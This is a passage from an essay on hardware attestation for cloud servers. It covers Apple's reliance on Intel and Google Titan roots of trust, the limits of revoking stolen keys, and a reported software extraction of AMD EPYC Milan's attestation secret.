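Apple's ledger of Google Cloud machines works like a list of permitted processors, and its requirement for two roots of trust means that stealing one vendor's key shouldn't be enough to fake an attestation. An outsider with a stolen Intel key would still need to defeat Google's Titan chip. But Google designs Titan and runs the data centre, so if the two roots are Intel and Titan, the check on Google depends mainly on Intel's processor, which Google's technicians can physically reach. In that case, publishing the software and limiting what one machine can learn about any user protect against Google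 better than the additional chip does.

Chip makers can revoke a stolen key, and clients that check its status will then reject it. This works only if someone notices the theft. The Intel key that Chuang and colleagues extracted came from a machine in good standing, and a criminal who extracted such a key would keep the theft secret. Clients that use a saved list of revoked keys also need to update it often.

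*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone could extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, a generation of AMD server processors, so the argument about physical access doesn't apply. AMD derives each chip's signing key from this secret and its firmware version. A security update therefore gives the chip a new key, and clients can reject reports signed with the old one. But anyone with the secret can also calculate the new key and sign a report that the machine is fully updated when it isn't. Because revoking the key for one firmware version doesn't prevent this, a careful client would have to reject the affected chip permanently, or stop accepting Milan processors altogether if it can't tell which ones are affected.
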